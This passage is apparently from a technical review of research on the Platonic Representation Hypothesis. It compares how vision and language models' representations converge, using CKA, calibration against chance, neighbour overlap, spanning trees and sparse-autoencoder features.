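where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If monkeys and bananas occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 1.39, whether the model learns this from pictures or from words. The derivation assumes that pictures and text carry exactly the same information about each event, which real captions don't. More detailed captions did increase the overlap between vision and language models.

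### Are strong models alike on every dataset?

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers computed CKA between every pair of models. They then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. For example, if three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one dataset and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on another, the correlation is 1 even though the scores differ, because they are evenly spaced and in the same order on both datasets.

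The correlation averaged 0.756 across pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. A correlation of 0.756 means that scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in scores on another.

Image-text models such as CLIP were the most similar to one another. Self-supervised models were less similar, but their similarity varied the least from one dataset to the next. Supervised models varied the most in how similar they were to other models, particularly image-text models. Model size mattered less than the objective, and architecture hardly mattered.

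One possible explanation is that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so its relations to other models change when the test images show something else. The paper also offers two alternatives, that self-supervised objectives vary more and that the layer used for self-supervised models may be further from their training task.

On ImageNet, many pairs of models had high accuracy but dissimilar representations (low CKA). On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, strong models had similar representations. The paper suggests that ImageNet photographs contain many contextual clues, so several strategies can work, while telling similar flowers apart requires a more limited set of features. Mahner and colleagues' study of 162 models also found no relation between ImageNet accuracy and how universal a model's features were.

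The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised, and no image-text model was trained on ImageNet. The similarity among image-text models could therefore come partly from their web data.

### Correcting for chance similarity

Larger models can also seem more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified width and depth as two of these reasons.

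Width matters because CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average value when pictures are paired with random captions:

chance CKA = √(D₁ · D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions and n is the number of pairs. With 1,024 pairs, chance CKA is 0.10 if both representations have 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 if both have 400. Chance overlap for ten neighbours is 10/1,023, however wide the models are.

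Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 24 and 48 layers have 1,152.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and take the highest score.
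2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, using the same order for every layer, and take the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and set a threshold c at the 95th percentile of all the scores, including the original one.
4. Rescale the original score: calibrated score = max(0, (score − c) / (1 − c)).

Suppose a small model has a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the larger model seems less similar after calibration.

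Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

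Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not vice versa. The results don't rule out global convergence, and Gröger and colleagues say they report whether there is evidence of convergence, not whether it has been proved.

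### How close are the shared neighbours?

Among 1,024 varied pictures, even a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched much larger collections. There, a vision model can match a photograph of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Both models find good matches, but they choose different pictures.

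For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the inputs within them differently. They argue that the "local" agreement that remained after calibration is also coarse, since ten neighbours are 1% of the original test set. They also found that overlap stopped rising with language ability among more recent models.

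Shi and colleagues respond that searching for ten neighbours in a larger collection is a stricter test, so some of the fall is due to the change of scale. They measured this effect in collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling of the collection lowered overlap by about 33% for vision-language pairs and 14% for pairs of vision models, but by less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random seed.

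The last result shows that close neighbours can match between two networks, as well as distant ones. Close neighbours matched less between pairs of vision models, but the seed baseline came from language models, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the vision models' objectives.

### Do models share relations or distances?

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores exact distances with global measures that depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures differ in two ways at once: whether they are local or global, and whether they depend on exact distances. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs, each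 tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the share generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight if its length, d, differed between the models:

weight = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / t)

A smaller t makes the test stricter. If a link is 20% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.83 at t = 1 and 0.16 at t = 0.1. The trees kept 83.0% of their original overlap at t = 1, 34.9% at t = 0.1 and 5.5% at t = 0.01. Neighbour overlap fell at almost the same rate. A stricter test has to lower the scores, but the increase with model size also became weaker. You et al. conclude that models converge much more on relations between inputs, both local and global, than on distances.

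Minimum spanning trees give weaker evidence of shared global relations than they seem to, because they always include the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, which is a local relation. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that the models' trees shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this excess showed no clear trend with model size.

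### Can calibration hide global convergence?

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. When calibration uses the highest score over all layers, the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers where the two models are most alike. If the threshold grows faster with model size than the raw score does, calibration can remove or reverse a rising trend, as in the example with scores of 0.40 and 0.50.

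The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any model family. Whether models converge globally therefore remains open. The evidence that they do is also weak, since the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each rest on only three model sizes.

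Even the trend in neighbour overlap can depend on how researchers process the representations. Huh and colleagues' procedure limits extreme values before scaling each representation to length 1. Without that limit, the trend for BLOOMZ's middle layer changed from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA.

### How could the objective change distances but not neighbours?

Shi and colleagues arrange tests of similarity in a lattice, from strict to lenient. Two models with the same distances between inputs must also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same neighbours and spanning trees, but the reverse isn't true. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on the strictest test, but its main evidence comes from a lenient one.

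They proved that the objective can determine which tests two models pass. The proof compares InfoNCE with HaoChen and colleagues' spectral contrastive loss, in a simplified setting with a finite set of possible inputs. With enough data, a squared distance D in the InfoNCE model becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/(2τ)))

in the spectral model, where τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is unchanged, so both models have the same neighbours, but the largest is now 2.2 times the smallest instead of four times. More data can't bring CKA between the models up to 1. The representation that Huh and colleagues derived is thus not the endpoint of every contrastive loss.

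Simulations of this simplified setting confirmed the prediction, although near-universal agreement on the order of distances among eight inputs took about 17 billion training examples. Real networks did not behave as predicted when Shi and colleagues trained 64 pairs with the two losses on 500,000 small images, and every pair failed their test for shared neighbours. Changing the distances without changing their order explained only about 15% of the difference that remained after a linear adjustment, so the two losses led to differences that the theory doesn't cover.

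*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers another explanation for shared neighbours. It treats a representation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input. A photograph might combine "dog", "brown" and "grass". An input has the same attributes for every model, but the directions and weights depend on training. A model trained to ignore colour would give "brown" little weight. Photographs with many attributes in common would still be close together in any capable model, though the exact distances would vary.

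To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from text, image and image-text models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original representations, especially when one model processed images and the other text. MAE's original representations differed more than most from those of other models, but its sparse features were much closer to theirs. MAE may therefore represent many of the same attributes with different weights.

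Part of the higher overlap may also come from removing what most inputs have in common. The researchers removed features active on more than 10% of inputs, and subtracting the average representation was enough to raise overlap for every pair of models. Sparse features also vary between random seeds.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that representations of common words were more similar across text models than those of rare words. They suggest that representations learned from few examples are noisier. If so, larger training sets could make models more alike by reducing noise, even if their objectives still favour different attributes.

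### What would separate these explanations?

The table shows what each position implies for two capable, equally accurate models with different objectives. The row for Koepke and colleagues is based mainly on comparisons between vision models and language models, so two vision models may have more in common than it suggests.

| Source | Expected similarity | Evidence that would count against it |
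|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Nearly the same distances | Distances that remain less alike than between seeds as models grow |
| Gröger and colleagues | The same neighbours, but different distances | Growing agreement on distances at layers chosen in advance |
| You and colleagues | The same neighbours and spanning trees, but different distances | No growth in shared links beyond those to nearest neighbours |
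| Koepke and colleagues | The same broad categories, but different close neighbours | Agreement on close neighbours that approaches the seed baseline |
| Bangachev and colleagues | The same attributes, with different weights | Common attributes that probes can read from only one model |
| Shi and colleagues | Agreement on some tests but not others, depending on the losses | For InfoNCE and the spectral loss, different neighbours even with ample data |
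| *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* | Similarity on narrow datasets, but often not on ImageNet | The same degree of similarity on both |

Similarity scores alone can't settle the Platonic claim that models represent the same reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such scores don't establish what a representation is about. Two models could group the same photographs together, one because they show dogs and the other because they show lawns. Testing both models on photographs of dogs indoors and of empty lawns would distinguish them.

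To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with each objective on the same data, and repeat each run with different seeds. They could then compare the similarity between models trained with different objectives to the similarity between models that differ only in seed. Models are converging across objectives only if the gap between these two similarities narrows as size increases. If both rise equally, training is becoming more reproducible, but the objective still makes as much difference.

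A test of convergence would have to fix the layers and preprocessing in advance and cover both close and distant neighbours on several kinds of images. Fan and colleagues' CLIP, Web-DINO and Web-MAE models would be a good starting point because they share training images and come in several sizes. Web-DINO's growing resemblance to a language model doesn't show whether the three objectives' representations became more alike.
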